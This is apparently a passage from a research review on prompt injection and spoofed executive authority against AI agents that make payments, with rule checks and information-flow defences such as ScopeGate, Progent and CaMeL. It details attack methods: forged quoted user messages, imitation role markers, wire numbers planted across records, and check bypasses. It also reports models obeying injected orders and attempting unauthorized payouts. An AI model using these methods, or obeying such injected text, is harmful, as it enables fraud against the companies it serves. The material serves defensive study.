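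These experiments suggest that agents readily act on plausible requests, and that a claim of authority matters most when it appears to lift a prohibition. The distributor's agent is allowed to pay anyone up to $250,000, so the impostor has no prohibition to lift, and the finance chief's name may add little to a convincing invoice. An instruction that every new account needs the finance chief's approval would probably stop many requests, but it would also give the impostor a reason to forge that approval.

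### A changed wire number

Wei and colleagues' account of how they developed their email attacks includes a close parallel to the bank-detail change:

1. An email in the treasurer's name supplied new payment details. The agent compared them with five other records in the workplace, found that the five agreed with each other and not with the email, and flagged a likely case of business email compromise.
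2. The researchers put the new details in a reference file and had the email direct the agent to that file. The agent compared the file with the other records and rejected it as the odd one out.
3. The researchers planted a fraudulent wire number in five places: two sets of meeting notes, an audit record, a list of payees and a casual reminder email. The meeting notes presented the change as a routine update discussed weeks earlier. The agent found that the sources agreed and accepted the number.

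The agent first looked for evidence from somewhere other than the sender, which was better than what the accounts-payable staff did when they phoned the number in a fraudster's email. The third attack worked because the researchers had supplied all the evidence, which required much more access than sending an email. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who can put malicious content in only one channel, and this attack appears to go beyond that.

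An impostor who emails the distributor can't normally edit its list of payees. But if the agent saves letters and meeting notes from its mailbox into a shared folder, the impostor can send several documents over a few weeks, and the agent would later find them in the company's own records. Comparing sources helps only if at least one of them is outside the impostor's control, such as the supplier's answer to a phone call.

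The form of a false message also affected whether the agent noticed it. Wei and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 three versions of a fake compliance page. Two contained instructions to update a record, and the agent refused both times, once calling the page a prompt injection attack. The third only stated that a value did not match, and the agent copied the false value into a report for a vice president. Three cases with one model don't establish a general rule, but they are consistent with the concern that an agent may accept a planted note of approval because the note contains no command to resist.

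Agents were harder to fool when they had good records of their own. Wei and colleagues designed 12 successive versions of a web page with false financial data, and no leading model preferred any of them to its local files. Longer conversations made Claude Sonnet 4.6 easier to fool. On eight finance cases, the attack success rate rose from 50 percent at 10 turns to 77.5 percent at 64 turns. A short test may therefore understate the risk for an agent that works all day in the same conversation.

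### How models infer the speaker

In the attacks described so far, the agent could correctly identify a message as an email and still be wrong to act on it. In role spoofing, the model misidentifies part of the email as a message from its user. The markers that label each part of a model's input should prevent this. If an outsider types a marker's characters into an email, the software encodes them as ordinary text, so the model only has to find the latest genuine marker and use the label beside it.

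Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that models instead rely on two kinds of cue that an attacker can imitate. The first is content, since a short instruction sounds like a user and a block of structured data looks like a tool's output. The second is formatting, including text that merely resembles a marker. To separate the two, the researchers inserted misleading text into conversations and asked models whether a phrase had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the content was misleading but failed when random text had imitation markers around it. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

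An attack that combines both cues is therefore hard to resist. Edelman and colleagues tried one in AgentDojo, a widely used test environment in which agents do office tasks. They gave each model the same malicious orders twice, first as genuine user messages and then as fake user messages inside a tool's output. The ratio of the two obedience rates shows how closely the model's obedience to the fake user matched its obedience to the real one.

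| Model | Obeyed from the real user | Obeyed from the fake user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

The ratio divides the share of the fake user's orders that a model obeyed by the share of the real user's orders that it obeyed, so it is not an attack success rate. Claude Opus 5's ratio is above 100 percent because it obeyed 29.7 percent of the fake user's orders and slightly fewer of the real user's. The models refused many orders from both users because the orders were plainly harmful, so the ratio is a better measure than the success rate of whether a model can tell the users apart. Four of the six models could barely do so.

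Models that refuse harmful orders still give the distributor little protection, because paying a supplier is a normal task. A second test by Edelman and colleagues is closer to the distributor's situation, since the attacker ordered everyday jobs, such as forwarding an email, in five settings that included bank accounts. The agent completed the attacker's task more than 95 percent of the time with every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 percent.

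These rates come from tests in which the attacker could put any characters into a tool's output and have them reach the model unchanged. A well-built mail tool could remove or rewrite anything that resembles a marker. That would weaken the formatting cue, but wording that sounds like the user would still get through. The rates are probably too high for an agent with such a tool and about right for one that passes raw email to its model.

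Edelman and colleagues found that training a model against one cue did little to protect it against the other. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to ignore misleading content. It then resisted new examples of the same kind, but its accuracy against a few styles of imitation marker rose only to 36.2 percent, and it still failed against imitations of its own format. Training it against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content. A developer who trains a model on familiar attacks could therefore see better test results while the model remains vulnerable to a different imitation of the user.

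The researchers had more success with a detector outside the conversation. They trained a probe, similar to those of Ye and colleagues, to show whether the model was treating each piece of text as tool output. The software always has a record of which text came from a tool, and the detector raises an alarm if the probe's result doesn't match that record. The detector separated clean conversations from attacked ones almost perfectly, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. Asking the model who had spoken was less reliable, because the attacker could include an instruction to answer falsely.

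Such a detector catches only cases where the model mistakes the source of a message. If the distributor has told its agent to follow the finance chief's emailed instructions, the model can correctly identify an impostor's message as an email and still pay, and the detector would find no discrepancy.

### Attackers who revise their messages

Most of the tests above used attacks that the researchers had written in advance, but a fraudster who fails can try again with a different story. Attacks that change in response to the defence are called adaptive, and they have been much more successful than fixed ones.

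Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, let attack and defence take turns. In their simulation, one agent tried to get confidential information about a person from another agent. A language model read the transcripts and rewrote the attacker's instructions, then did the same for the defender. The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent means that the defender gave everything away in its first action. This score takes speed into account, so it isn't the share of attacks that succeeded. Over five scenarios it changed as follows:

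1. Direct requests for the information scored 3.4 percent.
2. The attacker began to claim that the person had consented and that the matter was urgent. The score rose to 76 percent.
3. The defender began to require confirmation from the person concerned. The score fell to 2.5 percent.
4. The attacker sent that confirmation itself, posing as the person. The score rose to 42.2 percent.
5. The defender began to verify the sender at each step and to contact the person if necessary. The score fell to 7.1 percent.

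The search found forged consent and impersonation without anyone suggesting them. The impersonation was crude. The attacker wrote from its own email account under the other person's name, so software that compared addresses would have caught it. Zhang and Yang also tried this attack on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Atlas browser, using a live Outlook mailbox, and it succeeded in three of five trials. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the failure also occurs outside the simulation.

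The last defence held up well, and the researchers found it hard to find another attack that did better against it. However, the defence consisted of written instructions, so it depended on the model following them. With the weaker GPT-4.1 nano as the defender, the score was 16.1 percent.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran an adaptive attack on the email assistant from their paired-email test. The attacker, a language model that had read the assistant's instructions, could make three separate series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email that its user had not authorized. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the adaptive attack succeeded in 96.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails.

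Persistence explains only part of this increase, because the attacker's first email worked in 61.4 percent of cases. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The assistant had recognized the original email as a prompt injection, but it treated the forged quotation as the user's own instruction. In one variant, the attacker dated the forged message after a restriction the user had set, so it appeared to replace the restriction.

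Persuasion without forgery was less effective. When the researchers told the attacker to use only arguments, such as the harm a delay might cause, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate reached 79 percent against GPT-5.2, though it sometimes broke the rule by claiming that the user had agreed. For the distributor, the forged quotation is the more worrying method. An impostor could forward an invoice below a short invented exchange in which the finance chief approves it, much as the fraudster in the campaign Microsoft observed added a fake email thread. Software could expose the forgery by searching the finance chief's sent mail for the original, unless the impostor controlled that mailbox.

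Defences added to a model have also done badly against adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best-known study of this, used language models to rewrite attacks against twelve published defences and raised success rates from near zero to over 90 percent, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The 2025 paper also describes a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences in AgentDojo for cash prizes. A human attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The automated attacks only had to get the attacker's task done, so the human and automated success rates are not directly comparable.

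### Public competitions and developers' own figures

The largest set of attack attempts by people comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming contests, in which participants attack a system to find its weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and British and American government institutes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

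Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures count an attempt as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action. Without that requirement, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rises to about 16 percent. A company that sends $48,000 to an impostor loses the money whether or not the agent mentions it. However, the contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages an outside fraudster usually lacks.

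Contestants found at least one successful attack on even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions. It also describes a newer three-week public contest, with large prizes, that targets agents as companies deploy them. This newer contest should show the practical risk better, because a deployed agent may have filters and approval steps that a bare model lacks.

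The success rates that developers report for these attacks have fallen quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the contest, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 percent on the later Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the contest succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The set of attacks may have changed in between, but a fall this large probably means that models have become more resistant.

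Other tests show less steady progress. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several kinds of tools, 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded according to a language model judge and 15.4 percent according to a set of automatic checks. The judge's figures were 26.3 percent for GPT-5 and 12.6 percent for the newer GPT-5.4, but only 8.4 percent for the small GPT-5 Nano. A company can't assume that a larger or more capable model will be safer.

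Kurakin and colleagues then tested whether the rates below 1 percent meant that developers had solved the problem. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to make one harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording someone's vital signs while it books a tutoring session. They chose harmless goals because a model can refuse a harmful order by recognizing the harm, even if it has mistaken the attacker for its user. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details.

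Their attacker was a set of AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and studied one another's best attempts. Its strongest versions could reliably get even the most resistant models to obey. More capable attacking models succeeded more often. The harmless goals alone do not explain this success, since an older adaptive attacker with public code rarely succeeded, even against earlier models. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini, so a finished product should do better than their results suggest. Anthropic also adds protection outside the conversation. According to Edelman and colleagues, its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, discusses probes that flag injected instructions.

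### How low and high success rates can both be right

An average success rate over many phrasings understates how often an impostor will succeed after finding one that works. If the distributor's agent always obeyed five phrasings out of 1,000, testing phrasings at random would give a success rate of 0.5 percent, but an impostor who knew one of the five would succeed every time.

A fixed test also relies on attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers have had time to train newer models against them. A low score then shows that the old attacks no longer work, but it gives little information about new ones. The difference can be large. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.67 to 96.7 percent in the same job when an adaptive attack changed the emails.

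The two kinds of rate also have different denominators. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including the thousands in which contestants were still experimenting. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian divided by scenarios and counted a scenario as a success if any of up to 45 attempts worked. At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to find one that works. But when Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

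A real impostor might not get 200 attempts at the distributor, because somebody could notice the failures. But even without knowing which model the distributor uses, the impostor could practise in private on another agent and send only the email that worked best. The best emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker wrote for Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked without changes on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 percent of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6 percent. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time.

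Rehearsal is less useful if the practice agent differs from the real one in other ways. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker had read its target's instructions, and Gray Swan's contestants had seen the conversation they were attacking. An outsider would have to guess the distributor's payment rules and staff names, but an impostor who had taken over the finance chief's mailbox could find many of these there.

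The right figure for the distributor therefore depends on who is attacking. A fraudster's mass email, sent unchanged to a million companies, resembles a fixed test, and a recent model may well ignore most such emails. The people who defrauded Fideuram prepared a story, a cloned voice and supporting emails for one target, and the adaptive rates are the better guide to attacks of that kind.

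## Tests of rule checks on each tool call

If a well-prepared impostor can usually get a model to propose a payment, other software has to approve or block it. Most agent software already includes a list of tools the agent may use. Such a list could keep the distributor's agent from deleting files, but once it includes a payment tool, it doesn't limit whom the agent pays or how much. Per-call authorization can set those limits, because software outside the model checks each proposed action and its values before the action runs. For a payment, those values are the payee, the amount and, if possible, the purpose.

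### What three toolkits check by default

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three public codebases that developers use to connect models to tools: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer limit the list of tools offered to a model. (These lists are the "capability gates" of the title, not capabilities in the sense of unforgeable references.) By default, none of the three checked the values in a proposed call against a policy and blocked the call if they didn't match.

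LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model names and run it with the values the model supplies. LangChain usually checks first that the values have the right form, but an impostor's account number has the same form as a supplier's. Developers can require a person to approve the call, though neither toolkit does so by default. Stripe's toolkit lets a company restrict the kinds of action an agent may take, and the company's access key can restrict them further. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever customer, amount and currency the model chooses. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may run its own checks.

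The audit covers specific versions of the code, such as LlamaIndex 0.14.23, and later releases may differ. A company can test the version it runs by repeating Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, in which a script stood in for a deceived model and proposed changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system, and LlamaIndex failed in the same way.

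Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report this as a security flaw in the toolkits, because they leave authorization to whoever builds the agent. But the builder may mistake a tool list and a check on the form of the values for an authorization check.

### ScopeGate's decision, step by step

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's own program for making the missing check. No language model takes part in the decision. For each call that the agent proposes, the program asks:

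1. Is the tool on the policy's list? If not, deny the call.
2. Is every restricted value, such as an account number, among the values allowed for this tool? If not, deny.
3. If the tool moves money, is the amount an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling? If not, deny.
4. If the tool needs protection against repeats, has the surrounding software supplied an idempotency key, a unique code by which a payment system can recognise a second copy of the same request? If not, deny.
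5. Allow the call only if it has passed every check. If anything goes wrong along the way, deny it.

Suppose the distributor gives ScopeGate the same limits as the week-long capability described earlier, which allows payments of at most $10,000 each and only to the existing accounts of listed suppliers.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New-account payment, $48,000 | Denied at step 2 | The account is not on the list |
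| Bank-detail change | Denied at step 1 or 2 | Either the policy omits the editing tool, or the new account number is not an allowed value |
| Goods payment, $9,000 | Allowed | Known account, amount under the ceiling, no repeat |

The results match those for the capability, but the protection has a different weakness. The agent still uses a login with broad permissions, and ScopeGate sits between the agent and the payment system. If the agent can reach the payment system another way, such as through a web browser that is already logged in, the policy has no effect.

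A legitimate change of bank details would also fail, because the new account number would not be on the list until someone added it to the policy.

The protection against repeats is also narrow, because an idempotency key identifies a request rather than the debt being paid. If the impostor sent the same bill twice under different invoice numbers, the surrounding software might treat them as separate jobs and issue a key for each. Like the week-long capability, ScopeGate checks each payment separately and sets no limit on their total.

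### How well the checks held

Mellafe Zuvic first measured how often 27 models propose unauthorized actions. The attack success rate was the share of trials in which a model attempted such a call, whether or not the call took effect. It averaged 18.9 percent for 15 flagship models and 60.3 percent for 12 cheaper ones. Companies may well prefer the cheaper models for routine, high-volume work like processing invoices. In a separate comparison, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, never obeyed a crude order but attempted the same action in 57 percent of trials when it was presented as part of the user's task.

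A simulated payment assistant on WhatsApp received a subtle request to update payment details, written in the style of business email compromise. Two of the cheaper models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, each attempted the unauthorized payout in all 10 trials. ScopeGate denied every attempt at step 2 because the attacker's account was not on the list of allowed accounts. It denied nothing in ten trials with honest requests, five for each model.

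Mellafe Zuvic also tried 48 fixed tricks, including lookalike letters, invisible characters and misspelled tool names. None got past the finished version, but one had got past an earlier prototype. The prototype denied any amount greater than the ceiling, and the special value "not a number" passed because "greater than" is always false for it. The current version requires the amount to be within range, which "not a number" never is. In another test, a model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, none of which passed. The other 11 calls were malformed or legitimate.

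These tests were small, all the payments were simulated, and the person who ran them also wrote the program, the policy and most of the attacks. The denials follow from the rules if the code is correct, so the 77 attempts mainly tested for coding errors like the one in the prototype, and they can't rule out other errors. The ten honest requests are weak evidence about false denials, because a check that wrongly blocked one honest request in five would still pass all ten about 11 percent of the time. The test policy also listed only one merchant account, whereas the distributor would have to keep a long list of suppliers up to date.

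A larger experiment examined the model's mistake separately from its consequence. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and ran them with five small open models. After a model read the attacker's text and proposed an action, Hagverdiyev submitted that exact request under several sets of permissions, restoring the same starting conditions each time. The broad set allowed any action on any resource, while the narrower sets allowed only the actions and resources the task required.

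The models proposed 2,054 actions outside their tasks. Under broad permission, 1,649 of these took effect, and the rest failed for other reasons. None took effect under any of the narrower permission sets. Because the requests were identical, the difference must come from the permissions rather than from random variation between model runs. The experiment separates a (how often the agent is deceived) from c (how often the other controls fail to stop it) in the expected-loss formula.

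Hagverdiyev points out that correctly written checks should produce a result of zero. The result depends on someone specifying the right permissions for each task, which the researcher did by hand. The narrower permissions did not cause any permitted request to fail, but some models handled refusals badly. Under the basic version of the narrow permissions, Mistral 7B took a safe next step after only 54 percent of denials, while Qwen3 4B did so every time. The cases without a safe next step caused no further harm, but a company would need a person to finish the work.

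*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Under rules that allowed almost any payee and large amounts, 74.6 percent of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest rules, none of 879 attempts did, despite a $5,000 prize. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the checking software.

The contrast is less informative than it looks, because Uchibeke describes the strictest policy inconsistently. In one place the policy grants no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so the agent couldn't pay an honest supplier either. Elsewhere it permits transfers to approved recipients within a limit, which would be closer to what the distributor needs. The paper is clearer about speed. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network travel time, so delay is not a serious objection to running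 it before every payment.

### Orders that stay within the rules

Leong, whose tests showed that models differ widely in obeying forged memory records, also built a monitor outside the model that makes two checks. First, it lets a record reach the model only if the record is recent, has not been used before and carries a valid keyed digest, the kind of code that protects a macaroon. Second, it allows a file to be deleted only if the surrounding software also holds a token that covers the file's location and that the model never sees.

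Leong tested the monitor with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a real set of files, and compared the files before and after each trial. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before they reached a model. In the 600 trials that involved a model, the models made 83 attempts to delete a file outside the token's scope, but no such file was deleted.

A correct rule can still be coded incorrectly. In a separate test, the monitor accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because it calculated a negative age and counted the record as recent. Leong fixed the error, which an attacker could exploit only with a valid signing key.

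The monitor did not block deletions that its rules allowed. In 42 trials, a validly signed record contained an attacker's order to delete something inside the permitted folder, and the software held a valid token for that folder. The deletion went ahead in 31 of these trials (74 percent), compared with 120 of the 150 trials (80 percent) in which the owner had really approved a deletion. Many of Claude's replies had hit a length limit before the model finished its request. With a higher limit, the figures rose to 36 of 42 (86 percent) for the attacker and 144 of 150 (96 percent) for the owner.

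This is the most important result in Leong's experiment for the goods payment. The forged records and the attempts to reach other folders resemble the new-account payment, where something about the request breaks a rule. Like the deletion orders, the goods payment breaks no rule, so the check has no effect on it, c equals 1, and the company's loss depends entirely on the agent's judgement. The 74 percent comes from a handful of deletion orders and three models, and it can't predict how often an agent would pay for the goods.

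*KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, reports the same limit. The system ties each approval to the exact action and values, and it blocked an action based on a forged approval in a tool's response. But when the researchers deliberately gave it a permissive policy, it issued valid authorization for an undesirable action, which then ran. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes this kind of harm among competing agents when one misreports how severe something is. A monitor that checks only which resources an agent uses lacks the information needed to expose the false report.

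One of Uchibeke's sample policies checks the purpose of a refund by requiring a reason code from an approved list. But the agent fills in the code, so an impostor with a plausible story would get a plausible code. A useful rule would compare the payment with a record that the agent cannot write, such as a purchase order that the distributor's buyers entered. If the impostor told the agent to pay for goods, the payment would have no matching purchase order unless the impostor had also deceived the buyers. Rent, electricity and urgent repairs often have no purchase order, so the distributor would have to handle those bills another way.

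Stricter rules can also block legitimate work. In another of Leong's tests, the software blocked privileged requests according to where they came from. The attack success rate fell from 18.5 percent to zero, but the full set of controls also blocked every harmless privileged request from a user or a tool.

### Who writes the rules

ScopeGate requires people to write and maintain a policy, but a language model can do much of that work. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the user's request and writes rules for that task before the agent reads anything from outside. If the user wants a summary sent to Alice, for example, the rules can allow messages only to Alice. The model proposes updates to the rules as the agent learns more.

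Those updates are a weak point, because by then the model may have read an attacker's text. Progent therefore passes each update to a solver, a program that settles logical formulas. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) the set under the update, the update takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other update needs approval. An attacker may get the model to propose wider rules, but cannot put them into effect unless whoever controls approvals agrees.

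On AgentDojo, the attack success rate with GPT-4o fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, while the agent completed its tasks about as well as before. Shi and colleagues had set the system to automatically approve every update that widened the rules, to imitate a careless user. With a careful person reviewing the rules, the rate was zero. Only 6 percent of updates widened the rules, so a person would seldom have had to decide. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

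People still write part of the policy. Shi and colleagues wrote general rules for AgentDojo that permitted harmless read-only tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on hand-written policies being correct and complete, and that hostile text in a tool's output may cause an update to loosen the limits. The solver addresses the second problem only if the approver is careful. *Sapien* (2026), a later system, has a model write one policy for each task before the agent starts. Sapien returns denied calls to the agent for correction instead of asking the user to decide.

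Progent fits the distributor's case less well than its scores suggest, because it assumes an honest user and excludes attacks that stay within the rights a task needs. If the distributor treated emails from the finance chief as user requests, the model would write the rules from the impostor's email, and they would allow the $48,000 payment to the impostor's account. If a clerk instead asked the agent to pay the week's invoices, the request would not name the payees. The model would have to either permit any payee from the start or propose a wider policy as the agent opened each invoice. The second option would probably require the clerk's approval far more often than the 6 percent in AgentDojo.

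*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) writes its rules without a language model. It starts from the permission groups that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish for outside applications, calculates the smallest set of groups that covers the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve that set once, for the session or permanently. Leading commercial models given the same job found the smallest sufficient set only 70 to 83 percent of the time. Companies also request too much access. ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and the extra ones allowed it to change and delete mail.

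MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the agent's running time. Instead having a model choose the permissions cost about 6 cents more per request in the most complex tasks. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm permissions at rates of 18 to 60 percent, depending on how cautious they were. Zhu and colleagues did not measure attack success or task completion.

The larger difference for the distributor is that MiniScope doesn't restrict the values in a call. Once somebody approves a permission to make payments, it covers the $48,000 payment to an unknown account as well as the $9,000 payment to a known one. MiniScope would prompt the user about the bank-detail change only if nobody had yet approved edits to supplier records, which are part of the agent's normal work.

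| | ScopeGate | Progent | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The company | A model, with general rules and approvals from people | The service's published groups, with the user's approval |
| Can restrict payee and amount | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect on honest work | No denials in 10 trials | Task completion about the same | Not measured |
| Burden | Keeping lists current, not measured | 6% of updates need approval, plus extra model calls | 1–6% more running time, 18–60% confirmation rate |

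*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should measure false denials, delay and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. The gaps in the table make a fair ranking impossible. Progent has the best evidence that an agent can keep working under such rules, and it suits assistants whose tasks change from hour to hour. For accounts payable, a fixed policy like ScopeGate's seems the better choice, because a company's suppliers change slowly and it already keeps a list of them.

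### If the impostor changes the supplier list

ScopeGate's results all assume that the list of allowed accounts is correct. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. The distributor would break this condition if ScopeGate took its allowed accounts from the supplier records, because the agent edits those records.

The impostor would then only need to get the bank details changed. If ScopeGate let the agent update the supplier's record, the new account would become an allowed value, and ScopeGate would block payments to the supplier's real account because it would no longer be on the list.

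Checking the supplier's name would not help, because a familiar name can lead to an unfamiliar account. Leong's experiment included a similar trap, a link inside the permitted folder that pointed outside it. The models made 34 attempts to delete files through the link. A simple check of the written path would have allowed all of them, but the monitor followed the link to its real destination and denied them all. The payment check therefore has to look up the final account number and compare it with a list that the agent cannot edit.

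With a separate list, a falsified record would cause the payment to be denied, and the supplier would go unpaid. Someone at the distributor would then have to find out why the account numbers differ. If that person called the supplier on a known phone number, the fraud would probably end. If they assumed the list was out of date and copied the account number from the supplier record, they would approve the impostor's account themselves. A clerk who updated the list from the agent's summary of an email would make the same mistake, because the account number would still have come from the model.

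## Tests of capability and information-flow designs

Information-flow control is designed to stop an outsider's account number from passing as the company's own. It tracks where data came from and restricts its use, as in the labelling scheme by Rajani and colleagues. The number therefore still counts as an outsider's after a model has read and repeated it. Several research groups have built agents that work this way, and others have built agents that need a fresh capability for each action.

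### The new-account payment in CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the best-known of these designs, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the agent's work between two language models and a piece of ordinary software. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program containing the tool calls that the task needs.
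2. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps whatever the tools return in variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. Where the program needs something from outside text, such as a summary, a second model reads the text and returns a value. This quarantined model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and carries the labels over to anything calculated from it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy.

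CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but they describe data and are not unforgeable references that carry a right.

Suppose a clerk at the distributor asks such an agent to pay the latest invoice from supplier 212. The impostor has sent an invoice in that supplier's name, with an added sentence claiming that the finance chief wants $48,000 sent to a new account. The planning model writes the program without seeing the invoice. The program fetches the invoice, uses the quarantined model to extract the amount due, looks up the supplier's account in the company's list, and makes one payment. The added sentence may mislead the quarantined model, but the model can only return an amount, which cannot add a second payment to the program. At worst it returns $48,000, and the distributor overpays a real supplier.

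The labels matter if the planning model writes a program that also takes the account number from the invoice. The quarantined model could then return the impostor's account number. The interpreter would label the number as coming from an outside document, and a policy that accepts payees only from trusted sources would stop the payment. The distributor couldn't apply the same rule to amounts, because those have to come from the invoices.

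Now suppose the agent receives the impostor's order as a request from its user. This could happen if the impostor stole the finance chief's login, or if the distributor set up the agent to treat the finance chief's emails as requests. The planning model reads the order and writes a program with a single payment of $48,000 to the account named in the order. The quarantined model has nothing to read. The amount and account come from the user's request, so the interpreter labels them as trusted, and the payment goes through under the same policy.

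CaMeL works as designed in both cases. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state its underlying assumption that the user, the planning model and the tools are trusted and only some outside data is hostile. Spoofed executive authority breaks that assumption when the system accepts the impostor as the user. A $10,000 ceiling would still stop the payment, but it would also do so without the second model or the labels.

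The table shows all three requests under a policy that accepts account numbers only from trusted sources.

| Request | In a document the agent reads | From an impostor accepted as the user |
|---|---|---|
| New-account payment | Stopped | Goes through |
| Bank-detail change | Stopped, as is a genuine change sent the same way | Goes through |
| Goods payment | Goes through if the clerk asks the agent to pay that supplier's bill | Goes through |

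The goods payment passes by either route, as it did with the week-long capability and with ScopeGate.

### CaMeL on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the test environment used in the studies of role spoofing and Progent, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It has 97 user tasks and, in the version that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes, 36 attacker tasks. In each attacked trial, the agent works on a user task and reads data containing an attacker's instruction. The attack success rate is the share of these trials in which the agent completes the attacker's task. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without attacks. The user is always genuine, so AgentDojo does not test cases where the system accepts an impostor as the user.

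When other groups reran CaMeL, it stopped the attacks but often failed to complete the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded and that the agent completed 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack. *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, also reports an attack success rate of zero, but the agent completed only 30 percent of tasks, less than half as many as an undefended agent. CaMeL's planning model has a harder job than an ordinary agent's model because it must write a working program before it sees any data. CaMeL should therefore reduce task completion less with stronger models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found this trend with an extended version of CaMeL.

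Newer models could still no longer complete many tasks once the label policies were on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without these policies. The totals in the last column differ because some of the attacked runs did not finish.

| Policies | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
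| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

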